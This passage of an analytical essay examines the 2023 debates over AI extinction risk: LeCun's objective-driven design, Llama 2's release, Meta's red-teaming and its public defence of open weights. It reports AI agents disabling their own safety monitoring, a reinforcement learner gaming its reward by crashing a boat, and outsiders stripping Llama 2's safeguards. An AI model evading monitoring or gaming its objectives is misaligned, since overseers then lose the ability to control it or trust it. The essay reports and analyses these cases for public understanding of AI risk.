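Unlike many other optimists, LeCun had a design. He called it objective-driven AI and had sketched it in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its core is a world model, a component that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that will follow. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, the Google executive who had signed the Extinction Statement, LeCun explained how a machine would plan with a world model. The user specifies a target. The system then uses the world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and searches for one that reaches the target.

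The safety comes from the costs that the search tries to minimise. One cost is low when the predicted result is what the user asked for. Others, the guardrails, are high in any state the designers want to rule out. A coffee robot would have one cost that falls when the coffee reaches the table and another that rises steeply if its arm swings towards somebody's face. It would carry out only a plan that kept both low. LeCun told TIME that such a system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. A language model, in contrast, writes each word without checking the likely result against any such costs.

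Meta released an early piece of this programme, an image model called I-JEPA, at the Paris event. I-JEPA learns by predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts of a picture, whereas other models try to reproduce every pixel. LeCun thought this approach was essential for a world model, because much of the detail in any scene is unpredictable and a useful prediction has to leave it out. I-JEPA did well on several vision tests, according to Kahn. It did not plan or act, so it could not show whether the guardrails would work.

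The guardrails present two separate difficulties, because somebody has to decide what they should forbid and the machine has to recognise it. A collision is fairly easy to define, but no engineer can write out harm, deception or a user's real wishes as a formula applied to camera readings. The machine would have to learn to recognise them from examples, and what it learned might be slightly wrong.

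Bengio had explained in 2019 why even a slight error could be bad enough. LeCun had suggested that one AI might set the objectives of another, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one program makes images and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. If you hold the discriminator fixed and train the image-maker to score well with it, the image-maker ends up producing only a narrow range of images. A planner that searches for actions with a good safety score could similarly find actions that the guardrail misjudges, and a more powerful search would find more of them.

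Byrnes raised a related objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's design has a component called the intrinsic cost, which works roughly like inborn human drives such as pain. Byrnes argued that the system might turn out kind and controllable, as LeCun said, but only if researchers could solve a hard, unsolved problem with that component. One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed changes to the design that might address his objections, though neither side had a working system to test.

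LeCun thought critics exaggerated the difficulty of designing safe objectives for machines, because societies had been designing objectives for people for thousands of years in the form of laws. He told the Financial Times that even very capable machines could be controlled by encoding "moral character" into them. He believed this would be easier than governing people. A legislature can only reward or punish a person from outside, while an engineer can alter a machine's objective directly. Bengio agreed in 2019 that this was a real advantage.

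The comparison with law also weakens LeCun's case. Laws work fairly well on people because most people already care about others and no individual is strong enough to defy everyone else. They work less well on the powerful, such as the fossil fuel companies, which Russell said had foreseen global warming decades earlier and outmanoeuvred the people trying to stop it. LeCun himself wrote that society occasionally fails to control its corporations and governments, and called this a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

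Teaching a machine the rules may not make it care about them. Byrnes pointed to intelligent sociopaths, who know well what other people consider wrong but don't care. Objective-driven AI is meant to solve this problem by building the rules into the machine's motives. Whether it would succeed depends on the component that Byrnes thought nobody knew how to build.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun defended his position on 22 June, nine days after the Paris event, at a sold-out debate in Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall. It was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist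 at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (von Wendt, 2023). Von Wendt said he favoured the motion, so his summary needs some care. By his account, Mitchell thought that AI would remain below human ability for a long time and that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was coming and that a badly made one could be dangerous, but he expected people to make it well. He thought the risk was about as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark put the risk from AI above 10 percent, at least ten million times higher.

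Byrnes noticed that part of this gap came from wording. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit there was a risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire in cities, where residents hardly need to worry about a citywide fire because the fire chief thinks about it every day. LeCun's low estimate already assumed much successful safety work, so it was a poor reason to think that work unnecessary.

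Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Ninety-two percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first published a result of 61 percent for and 39 percent against. According to a comment under von Wendt's article, they later corrected this to 64 and 36 percent. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

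LeCun's side won because the rules reward the side that gains votes, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with it. The swing was small enough that it could have come from differences in who answered the email, since nobody outside the organisation knows how many people did. Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. If 10 percent had moved to LeCun's side and 7 percent had moved the other way, the result would have been the same. The audience had also bought tickets to hear about AI and existential risk, so its votes do not show what the public thought, let alone what experts thought.

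### LeCun's claims in December 2026

To his credit, LeCun made predictions that people can now check. His statement that language models are not capable of real reasoning is out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Models now also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires making a plan and replacing it if it fails.

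His forecast that developers would almost completely abandon language models within a few years was also wrong. The leading systems of late 2026 are still language models, with a great deal of further training and software built around them. LeCun has a partial defence. He told Manyika that a "pure" language model does not search for solutions, and that a system that generates many answers and picks the best is no longer pure. He also said in 2023 that something beyond word-by-word prediction was necessary, though he expected it to replace language models and developers instead added it to them.

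LeCun's claims about the physical world need to be judged separately. Mathematics and programming suit AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives the model an enormous amount of reliable feedback. Physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher offer nothing like this. A proof found by thousands of agents also does not show that a machine can learn to drive from 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. In 2026 LeCun still held that current systems came nowhere near animals in understanding the physical world, and the advances in mathematics do not refute him. They do weaken his use of this point to dismiss extinction fears. A system would not need to understand the physical world as well as a cat does to cause harm through computers or by persuading people to act for it.

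In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This counts against LeCun's assurance that nobody would deploy systems they could not control, though the incident was nowhere near the catastrophe he called preposterous. It does not count against his own design, since he had always said that language models were unsafe. The disclosure also makes one of his replies to Russell look dated. In 2019 he could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that trained systems simply carried out their tasks without regard to an objective, but companies now sell agents that pursue a goal for hours.

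LeCun has not changed his mind. By 2026 he had left Meta to chair AMI Labs, a start-up developing world models. In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported in May that he still thought extinction fears were wrong, and now called them "extremely destructive" because they were making some high school students depressed. Their distress may be a good reason to speak carefully about the risk, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

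LeCun told Manyika that even when machines are better scientists than we are, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs a gifted doctoral student. He also said the field needed a few more conceptual breakthroughs before it could build such machines. Nobody has yet been able to test his guardrails on a machine more intelligent than the people who designed them.

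## July 2023: the release of Llama 2 and Clegg's defence of it

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, five weeks after LeCun, speaking in Paris, had ridiculed fears of an AI takeover. The company had offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, until somebody leaked it. This time anyone who gave Meta their contact details and accepted its terms could download the weights, and businesses could build products on them free of charge. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, was Meta's preferred partner for the launch. *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (Al-Dahle, 2023) reports that Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in about a week.

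Much of the public defence of the release came from Clegg. He had to answer both people who feared extinction and people who worried about what criminals might do with a free copy of a capable model.

### The models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the research paper Meta published with the release, describes models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained them on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, about 40 percent more than it had used for the first LLaMA, and said that none of it came from users of its own services. Training took 3.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips. The release was attractive to universities and small companies because anyone could download the trained weights without paying for the training.

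Llama 2 was the best open model in Meta's comparison but was well behind the best closed one, OpenAI's GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the largest version of Llama 2 scored 68.9 percent, compared with 63.4 for the largest version of the first LLaMA and 55.4 for Falcon, a rival open model from Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 and GPT-4 scored 86.4. GPT-4's lead was wider in programming, where it solved 67 percent of the problems in one test and Llama 2 solved about 30 percent.

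Each size came in two versions. The base model only continues the text it receives, while Llama 2-Chat was trained further to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. Meta left toxic text in the base model's training data so that developers could use the model to build hate speech detectors, and because heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. Touvron and colleagues warned that developers should do significant safety tuning before deploying the base model.

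### How Meta trained and tested the chat version

Meta's annotators first wrote dangerous requests and good answers to them, which the model learned to imitate. After a few thousand examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote requests that might provoke a harmful answer, compared several of the model's replies and picked the safest. A second program, the reward model, learned from many such choices to give any reply a safety score. Meta then trained the chat model to produce replies that scored well.

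The last step was context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous request and collected the more careful reply. It then trained the model to give that reply without the instruction. This sometimes made answers vague, so Meta kept a new reply only if the reward model scored it higher than the old one.

More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave harmfully before release. They included Meta employees, contractors and specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity and election fraud. The testers found that early versions often gave unsafe answers without noting any problem, while slightly later ones would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues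 describe the findings as "marginal" and say Meta dealt with them. Meta had trained a fourth model, with 34 billion parameters, but held it back because the company had not had enough time to red-team it.

The testers measured progress by counting how many prompts per person per hour produced an answer that broke the rules. For the smallest model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so an expert who had needed about half an hour to get a bad answer now needed a little over two hours. At that rate, 1,000 people as skilled as the testers would still get about 450 bad answers in an hour, though many of these might be fairly harmless.

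Meta also compared chat models on roughly 2,000 hostile prompts, with three people judging each answer. Its unreleased 34-billion-parameter model and Falcon each gave unsafe answers to about 4 percent. Falcon did well partly because it usually wrote only a sentence or two. The comparison was not independent, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the content standards it used probably favoured Llama 2-Chat. Llama 2-Chat could also be too cautious, sometimes refusing harmless requests that contained words such as "bomb".

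### A licence with exceptions

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free. They must follow an acceptable use policy, which bans using the model for crime, weapons development, malware, disinformation, military purposes or the operation of critical infrastructure. They may not use the model or its output to improve any other large language model. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse for any reason.

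Robison (2023) pointed out in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that the clause seemed to exclude Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat. Meta declined to comment. The clause counts users on a fixed date, so it restricts companies that were already huge in 2023 but not a start-up that grows to that size later. This makes sense as protection against existing rivals, but it has no obvious safety purpose, since a company with 700 million users is no more likely than a small one to build a weapon.

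Meta nevertheless called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* objects to that label because, by the usual definition, an open-source licence may not discriminate against particular people or uses. Llama 2's user limit discriminates against some people, and its acceptable use policy discriminates against some uses. The organisation did not dispute Meta's right to keep its model from competitors. It also argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will prove valuable. A ban on work with controlled substances, for example, could rule out useful research.

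EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, made much the same complaint on 21 July but praised the licence as Meta's most permissive yet, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but far more open than other recent models of its quality.

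The licence was also much better at keeping Llama 2 from Meta's competitors than from criminals, because some restrictions were easier to enforce than others. A social network with hundreds of millions of users could hardly build the model into its app without being noticed, and it could lose money in court. Meta had little chance of detecting a fraudster who ran the model on a private computer, and it asked the public to report violations by email.

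Meta supplied a Responsible Use Guide for well-intentioned developers. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) found that the guide placed "a huge amount of trust" in them and was too vague to help much with hard cases. The think tank still considered open models worthwhile, partly because a developer can restrict one to a single task, such as comparing colleges, and have it reject all other questions.

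### Clegg's case for release

Clegg made his argument in a Financial Times article that July and on the BBC's Today programme the morning after the release. He said that many of the existential warnings concerned models that did not yet exist and that could think for themselves and reproduce. In the article, which Social Media Today quoted at length, he wrote that people were "still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop". He told the BBC that the models Meta was releasing were "far, far, far short" of superintelligence and in many ways "quite stupid". The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* carried the fullest version of that remark. *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually 'quite stupid'* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he compared them to giant autofill tools with "no innate autonomous intelligence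 at all".

Clegg was right that Llama 2 was nothing like superintelligence, but the Extinction Statement had not said that any existing model could kill everyone. Its signers wanted governments to prepare for later systems. Clegg's point is a good reason not to panic about Llama 2, but it does little to show that the signers were wrong.

Clegg also understated the models' abilities when he called them "vast textual databases". Meta had compressed 2 trillion tokens into at most 70 billion numbers, or about 29 tokens per number, which is far too little space to store the text, so the models had to learn patterns. The chat version had also learned to write what people preferred, a different skill from predicting how a web page continues. Meta's researchers opened their paper by saying that large language models "excel in complex reasoning tasks requiring expert knowledge". Meta emphasised the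 models' intelligence to customers and their stupidity to a worried public, although the two descriptions do not quite contradict each other, since a model can be useful to experts and still have no goals of its own.

Clegg also argued that openness makes AI safer. In the Financial Times he called it "the best antidote" to fears about the technology, because it allows "collaboration, scrutiny and iteration", according to National Technology News' *Openness around AI is 'the way forward', says Meta president*. In its announcement, Meta (2023) said that thousands of outside developers would stress-test the model and find faults the company had missed, which it would then fix in later versions. Meta had seen this happen with PyTorch, its free software for building AI, which became an industry standard.

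Llama 2's red-teaming supports part of this argument. Hundreds of people looked for faults, and the model improved, which suggests that scrutiny helps. But they did this before the release, while Meta still controlled the only copy, so their success doesn't show that scrutiny requires publishing the weights. Publishing them does allow some research that isn't possible through a chat window, because outsiders can examine the numbers inside the model and repeat experiments on a version that never changes. It also lets people Meta would never have hired look for problems, but some of them will have bad intentions and no reason to report what they find.

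Clegg also argued that firms no longer had a real choice about whether open models would exist. Developers were releasing them "all the time already", he said, so the question was how to do it responsibly. This is a reasonable point about marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds to what is already available, because anybody could find the leaked LLaMA and Llama 2 was only moderately better. But if every company uses this argument, each can release a model slightly more powerful than the last open one, and every increase will look small even if the total becomes large. Meta was also leading this process, since by its own tests Llama 2 outperformed every open model in the comparison.

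Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reached the opposite conclusion, and Taylor noted that he called the company's earlier practice of making its models freely available "wrong". OpenAI now sold access to its models, so he had a commercial interest in secrecy, as Meta had in openness. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told Robison that a capable free model would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. In GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence*, Clegg called the release a "win-win situation" and denied that Meta was acting as a charity.

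### How safe was "safer"?

Clegg told the BBC that he could assert "without any fear of contradiction" that Meta's models were safer than any other open-sourced models. The Irish Times, using a news agency report, broadened his quoted claim about open models into a claim that Llama 2 was safer than any large language model available on the internet. That would include ChatGPT, which did better than Llama 2-Chat on the truthfulness test that Meta used.

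Even the narrower claim was too strong. It is plausible for the chat version, whose largest model produced toxic text in only 0.01 percent of cases on a standard test. But Meta also released the base models, the largest of which produced toxic text in 24.6 percent of cases on the same test, more than the largest base versions of the first LLaMA (21.8 percent) and Falcon (23.4 percent). Touvron and colleagues wrote that Llama 2 "does not outperform other models on toxicity metrics", and thought the unfiltered training data might be the reason. Toxicity is only one kind of harm, and the base models were meant for developers, but Clegg's listeners would not have known that he was describing only the chat version.

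### The limits Clegg accepted

Clegg told the BBC that he "strongly agreed" AI needed regulation, and he did not argue that companies should publish every model. He wrote in the Financial Times that if the advances behind the most dystopian warnings became more plausible, they "may necessitate a different response". He thought there was time for guardrails to develop along with the technology.

This position was more moderate than LeCun's because it allowed that the warnings might one day be right. Its weakness is that the quoted passages don't specify what ability or test result would show that a model had left the foothills, so a company can always decide that its newest model is still there.

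In June, the month before it released Llama 2, Meta scrapped a plan to release an open version of Voicebox, a model that reproduces human voices, because it feared people would use it to deceive others. City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can't be kept* reported in 2024 that Joelle Pineau said the company had kept a speech-generation tool closed after "a good amount of reflection".

The decision also undermines the argument that a model is safe because it is stupid. Voicebox could not reason and was clearly not a step towards superintelligence. Meta still thought it too dangerous to publish, because a swindler can use a forged voice however little the program that made it understands. A model's intelligence matters a great deal to whether it might escape human control, but much less to whether people can misuse it, and misuse was the more immediate worry about Llama 2.

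### Hall's objection and the problem of recall

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who co-chaired a British government review of AI, raised that worry on the BBC. She asked how anyone would regulate open models, and whether the industry would regulate itself or work with governments. She said releasing them was "a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". In the BBC's report, reposted by MyJoyOnline, Clegg replied that the comparison was "hyperbole" and that Llama 2 could not even generate images, let alone "build a bio weapon".

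Clegg was right about the bomb, because Meta's weapons tests had found little and Llama 2 was weaker than models that millions of people already used. His remark about images was irrelevant, since the worry was about written instructions for weapons. He also had no real answer to Hall's question about regulation. A government that wants to change how a hosted model behaves can order one company to do it, but once thousands of people have the weights, the government would have to find all of them.

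The licence allows Meta to end the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete the model. A respectable company would probably obey. But the release is irreversible in practice, because Meta has no technical means of deleting a copy from somebody else's computer and can't know who received one from a friend or an anonymous website.

The difference between hosting a model and releasing it matters most when somebody discovers a fault later. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that a company that hosts its model can repair it once for everybody, while users of Llama 2 would each have to patch their own copy. He also said that a careless public report of the fault could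 show attackers how to exploit unpatched copies. His colleague Paul Scharre added that other people can strip a released model of its safeguards, and that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant had appeared online within a day. Meta's general answer, in the Llama 2 paper, was that it had tried to reduce the models' dangerous abilities as well as training them to refuse, and that working openly with other researchers would make AI safer.

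Meta could still change its policy after releasing Llama 2. The release did not oblige it to release the next model, and Clegg's "different response" might have meant keeping a later one private. This is a fair answer to the worry that a single open release makes further releases inevitable. But the decision before each release still matters a great deal, because a company cannot recall weights it has published, though it can publish withheld weights later if they turn out to be harmless. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to delay, unless delay has serious drawbacks or the model adds little to those already available. Meta followed this reasoning when it left its 34-billion-parameter model out of the July release.

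### A statement of support

Meta published its own signed statement with the release. The *Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI* says that "responsible and open innovation" brings scrutiny and trust to AI, and that opening "today's Llama models" will let everyone benefit. About 100 people signed it, including the investors Marc Andreessen, Paul Graham and Reid Hoffman, the heads of Shopify and Dropbox, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and professors from Berkeley, Harvard and universities in Africa, Latin America and Asia.

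Meta's statement of support resembled the Extinction Statement of seven weeks earlier. Both were short enough for people with different views to sign, and neither showed what share of experts agreed. Meta's list was less than a third as long, with a larger share of signers from business and a much smaller share of professors. Seven signers worked for or advised one venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Others were executives at Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which make chips that run such models. Al-Dahle later named Accenture, DoorDash, Dropbox, IBM, Shopify and Zoom among the companies adopting Llama 2, and people from all six had signed.

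The two statements also did not contradict each other. Meta's does not mention extinction, and the word "today's", in both its title and its text, limits the endorsement to models that existed in July 2023. Somebody could believe both that superintelligence might kill everyone and that a model weaker than GPT-4 should be free to download. The two lists of signatories therefore should not be read as opposing camps of experts, because the statements addressed different questions.

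### The White House commitments

The White House had left Meta out of its meeting with AI companies in May. On 21 July, three days after the release of Llama 2, it included Meta in a set of voluntary safety commitments, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Clegg called the commitments "an important first step" and a model for other governments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The commitments did not detail who would audit the companies or hold them to account, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

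The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the commitments. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm red-team their models, paying significant attention to whether a model could make it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, control physical systems or copy itself. Two days earlier Clegg had mentioned AI that could "reproduce itself" as an example of something that did not exist, and Meta was now promising to test for it. This was consistent with his view that such abilities might come later, but it suggests that Meta did not think the subject absurd. The text does not mention extinction, so joining did not mean accepting the Extinction Statement.

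Llama 2 did not breach these promises. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to ones more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and others given as examples. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4 and already public. The wording is less clear about later models. If "current" means July 2023, any Llama that surpassed GPT-4 would be covered. If the frontier moves as companies release better models, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader could keep publishing models without the promises ever applying.

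The promises about weights were harder to reconcile with Meta's practice of publishing them. For models within the scope, the companies agreed to protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal employees, and to limit access to staff who needed it for their work. The White House's public summary, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), adds that it is vital to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta could meet this condition by considering the security risks before intentionally publishing the weights.

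Scharre called that line "a gaping hole". In the same CNAS commentary, his colleague Tim Fist argued that many of the other commitments would become much less valuable if companies could open-source frontier models. Protecting a model from spies has a clear safety purpose if the company keeps the model private. If the company plans to publish it in a month, the protection mostly preserves a commercial lead, though it also prevents a leak before testing is complete.

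Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the gap reflected a real disagreement. Meta published some of its most advanced models and most of the other companies did not, so a text that all seven could sign had to leave open whether to publish them. The text also did not specify how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a danger, report it and still publish the weights without clearly breaking the commitments.

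Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Meta was not a founding member, but neither were Amazon and Inflection, so Meta's absence is only weak evidence that a disagreement over open weights or extinction risk kept it out.

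## September to November 2023: Meta's case in Washington and London

Members of Congress began questioning Meta's openness before Llama 2 came out. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak of the first LLaMA. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) concerns fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. It does not mention extinction, although the Extinction Statement had come out a week earlier.

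The senators were worried, for example, that when a user asked for a note posing as somebody's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. They complained that in its documents Meta measured the model's bias but hardly considered what would happen if the model got out. They asked what risk assessments Meta had carried out, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish. They wanted answers by 15 June.

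They acknowledged the case for open models, writing that many experts "compellingly argue" that open access helps outsiders find faults, and that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could entrench the dominant firms. VentureBeat nevertheless found experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science but otherwise declined to comment to the publication, and six weeks later it released Llama 2. In October, LeCun made the point about concentration much more harshly.

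### Zuckerberg at the Senate forum

On 13 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held a forum on AI for technology executives and figures from civil society. Zuckerberg, whom the White House had left out of its meeting in May, attended. His prepared speech, which Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), gives four reasons for releasing models openly: America should set the technical standard, since the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi; Meta could build in safeguards before release; open-source software is generally safer because more people inspect it; and free models help people and businesses that could not build their own.

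The third reason depends on a loose comparison between open-source software and open model weights. A programmer who finds a security hole in ordinary open-source software can read the faulty line and rewrite it, but nobody can find a model's harmful behavior by reading its 70 billion weights, though researchers can look for it by experiment. LeCun told senators the following week that the code behind LLaMA was "very simple and not particularly innovative" and that the weights were what mattered. The long safety record of open code is therefore only modest evidence about the safety of open weights.

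Zuckerberg also said that Meta were "not zealots about this", did not release everything, and would reconsider if AI systems came close to superintelligence. This went further than Clegg's promise in July of a "different response" if the direst warnings became more plausible, because Zuckerberg specified what would prompt Meta to reconsider. He accepted that openness might become too dangerous, which is much of what those warning of extinction wanted Meta to accept. But, like Clegg, he did not say how anyone would recognise that point or who would decide.

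The session was closed to the public, but The Washington Post reported that Tristan Harris, a social media critic and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his group had spent $800 to remove Llama 2's safeguards and had then obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg reportedly answered that anyone could find such information on the internet.

Harris's claim about the safeguards was well supported, since an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant had appeared within a day of the release. Zuckerberg's answer, if true, was a good one, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. Testing it would require giving the same task to people with the model and people with only the internet, and comparing how far they got.

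### LeCun before the Intelligence Committee

LeCun testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September, alongside Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. The transcript, in the committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers more than two hours. Most of the questions were about China, war and disinformation. Nobody asked LeCun whether AI might cause human extinction, and he did not bring it up.

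Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, pressed LeCun on guardrails. Warner said that talk of "democratizing access" reminded him of the social media companies of the late 1990s, which had promised to work out the guardrails later and, in his view, never did. He asked how Meta could give everyone access and still have guardrails. LeCun replied that the models released so far were basic infrastructure, like the software that runs the internet, and not very useful until somebody adapted them. He said open platforms had won on the internet because they were safer and easier to customise. He did not say what the guardrails would be. Warner answered that AI tools already on the market could do immediate harm by undermining trust in elections and financial markets.

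Ding agreed with LeCun that openness helps to spread a basic technology, as it did with the internet's protocols, but he was less convinced that it was the best way to limit harm from specific powerful models. OpenAI kept ChatGPT on its own servers and let developers connect to it under rules, so it could exclude users in China.

Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether Meta's safety team, or any company's, could tell if releasing a model was a good idea. LeCun described Meta's precautions in some detail, but his account had gaps. He said that Meta had vetted everyone who could download the first LLaMA, but he didn't mention the leak. He said that Meta had removed the most toxic material from Llama 2's training data, but the company's research paper explains why it left toxic text in. He also cited tests by friendly hackers at DefCon, a security conference held in August. Those tests may have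 improved later versions, but Meta had already released Llama 2 in July.

His argument from experience was better. He said that other open language models had been available for three years and that the predicted harm "has not materialized so far". This is evidence about weak models, but weaker evidence about more capable ones. Some misuse may also have gone undetected, since a fraudster who writes letters with a downloaded model has no reason to report it.

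### The boat and the computer

The committee came closest to discussing extinction when Ding described an OpenAI experiment in which a program learned to steer a boat in a racing game. The programmers rewarded it for points, expecting this to teach it to race well, but it learned to score faster by crashing. Warner thought this was only one step away from HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He asked whether the public should trust companies to do all their own testing if even well-meaning programmers could not foresee such a result.

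This was a milder, observed case of the problem that Russell had put to LeCun in 2019 with his coffee robot. LeCun did not discuss the boat. He told Warner that regulations exist because companies should not simply be trusted, and gave driver-assistance systems and medical imaging as examples of products that governments check before sale. Warner objected that Congress had done nothing similar for social media. LeCun replied that its side effects had been hard to predict and that companies had fixed most of them as soon as possible, often using AI. He added that future systems should not be judged by the faults of language models, and described the objective-driven design he had been promoting since the spring.

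Warner concluded that LeCun was still mostly saying "leave it to the enterprises to decide". That was a little unfair, since LeCun had just endorsed approval for products. But a model offered as a free download is not obviously a product in this sense. If governments check only what people build with it, the release, which is the only step that can't be undone, needs no approval from anyone outside the company.

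The other two witnesses wanted more outside scrutiny. Jensen suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Ding proposed that companies let outside researchers study a model at several stages of its training to watch its abilities develop. This would provide much of the extra scrutiny that Meta said came from openness, without giving everyone a permanent copy of the model.

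Senator Jon Ossoff, who thought the discussion focused too much on risk, asked LeCun what he was proposing. LeCun said that governments should not require openness, but that openness "should not be regulated out of existence". Some people argued that future AI would be too dangerous for everyone to have, but LeCun's view, and Meta's policy, was that openness made the basic technology safe. He imagined a time, perhaps ten or twenty years away, when people would get all their digital information through AI assistants that were possibly smarter than they were. He said that a system like that "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous".

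Six days earlier, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would reconsider openness as AI approached superintelligence. LeCun was arguing that openness would matter more as machines became smarter. The two positions are compatible if an assistant somewhat smarter than its user is still far from superintelligence, but they are in tension, and no senator asked which one was Meta's.

### The testimony and the interviews

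LeCun's prepared testimony is much milder than anything he told reporters that year. He wrote that advances in AI were bound to make people uneasy and that he could understand why. He admitted that the success of language models had surprised him. He saw an "urgent need" for governments to agree on common standards, and said Meta would welcome regulators' help in setting requirements for transparency and red-teaming. The testimony does not mention extinction, doomsayers or the motives of other companies.

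LeCun and Zuckerberg evidently took some of their wording from a shared company text. Both named safety and access as the "two defining issues" and called access to the best AI an "increasingly important driver of opportunity" for individuals, companies and economies, in nearly identical sentences. LeCun's version leaves out Zuckerberg's remark about superintelligence.

In an interview with the Financial Times a month later, he called the idea that AI might kill humanity preposterous. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates the interview to 19 October. He also said that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", and that leading technology companies had a "superiority complex" because they thought only they could be trusted with AI.

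The testimony and the interview do not quite contradict each other, because LeCun had distinguished since April between regulating products, which he supported, and regulating research, which he opposed. He in effect repeated the distinction when he told the newspaper that regulating the most advanced models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had built a jet. The comparison helps him less than it seems to. The United States passed a law in 1926 to license pilots and certify aircraft, so jets entered an industry already used to inspection. LeCun could fairly reply that the law covered aircraft in service and did not restrict designers' research.

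Meta's witness was conciliatory with the senators who might write the rules, while newspaper readers heard that the demand for rules was partly a trick.

### The charge of regulatory capture

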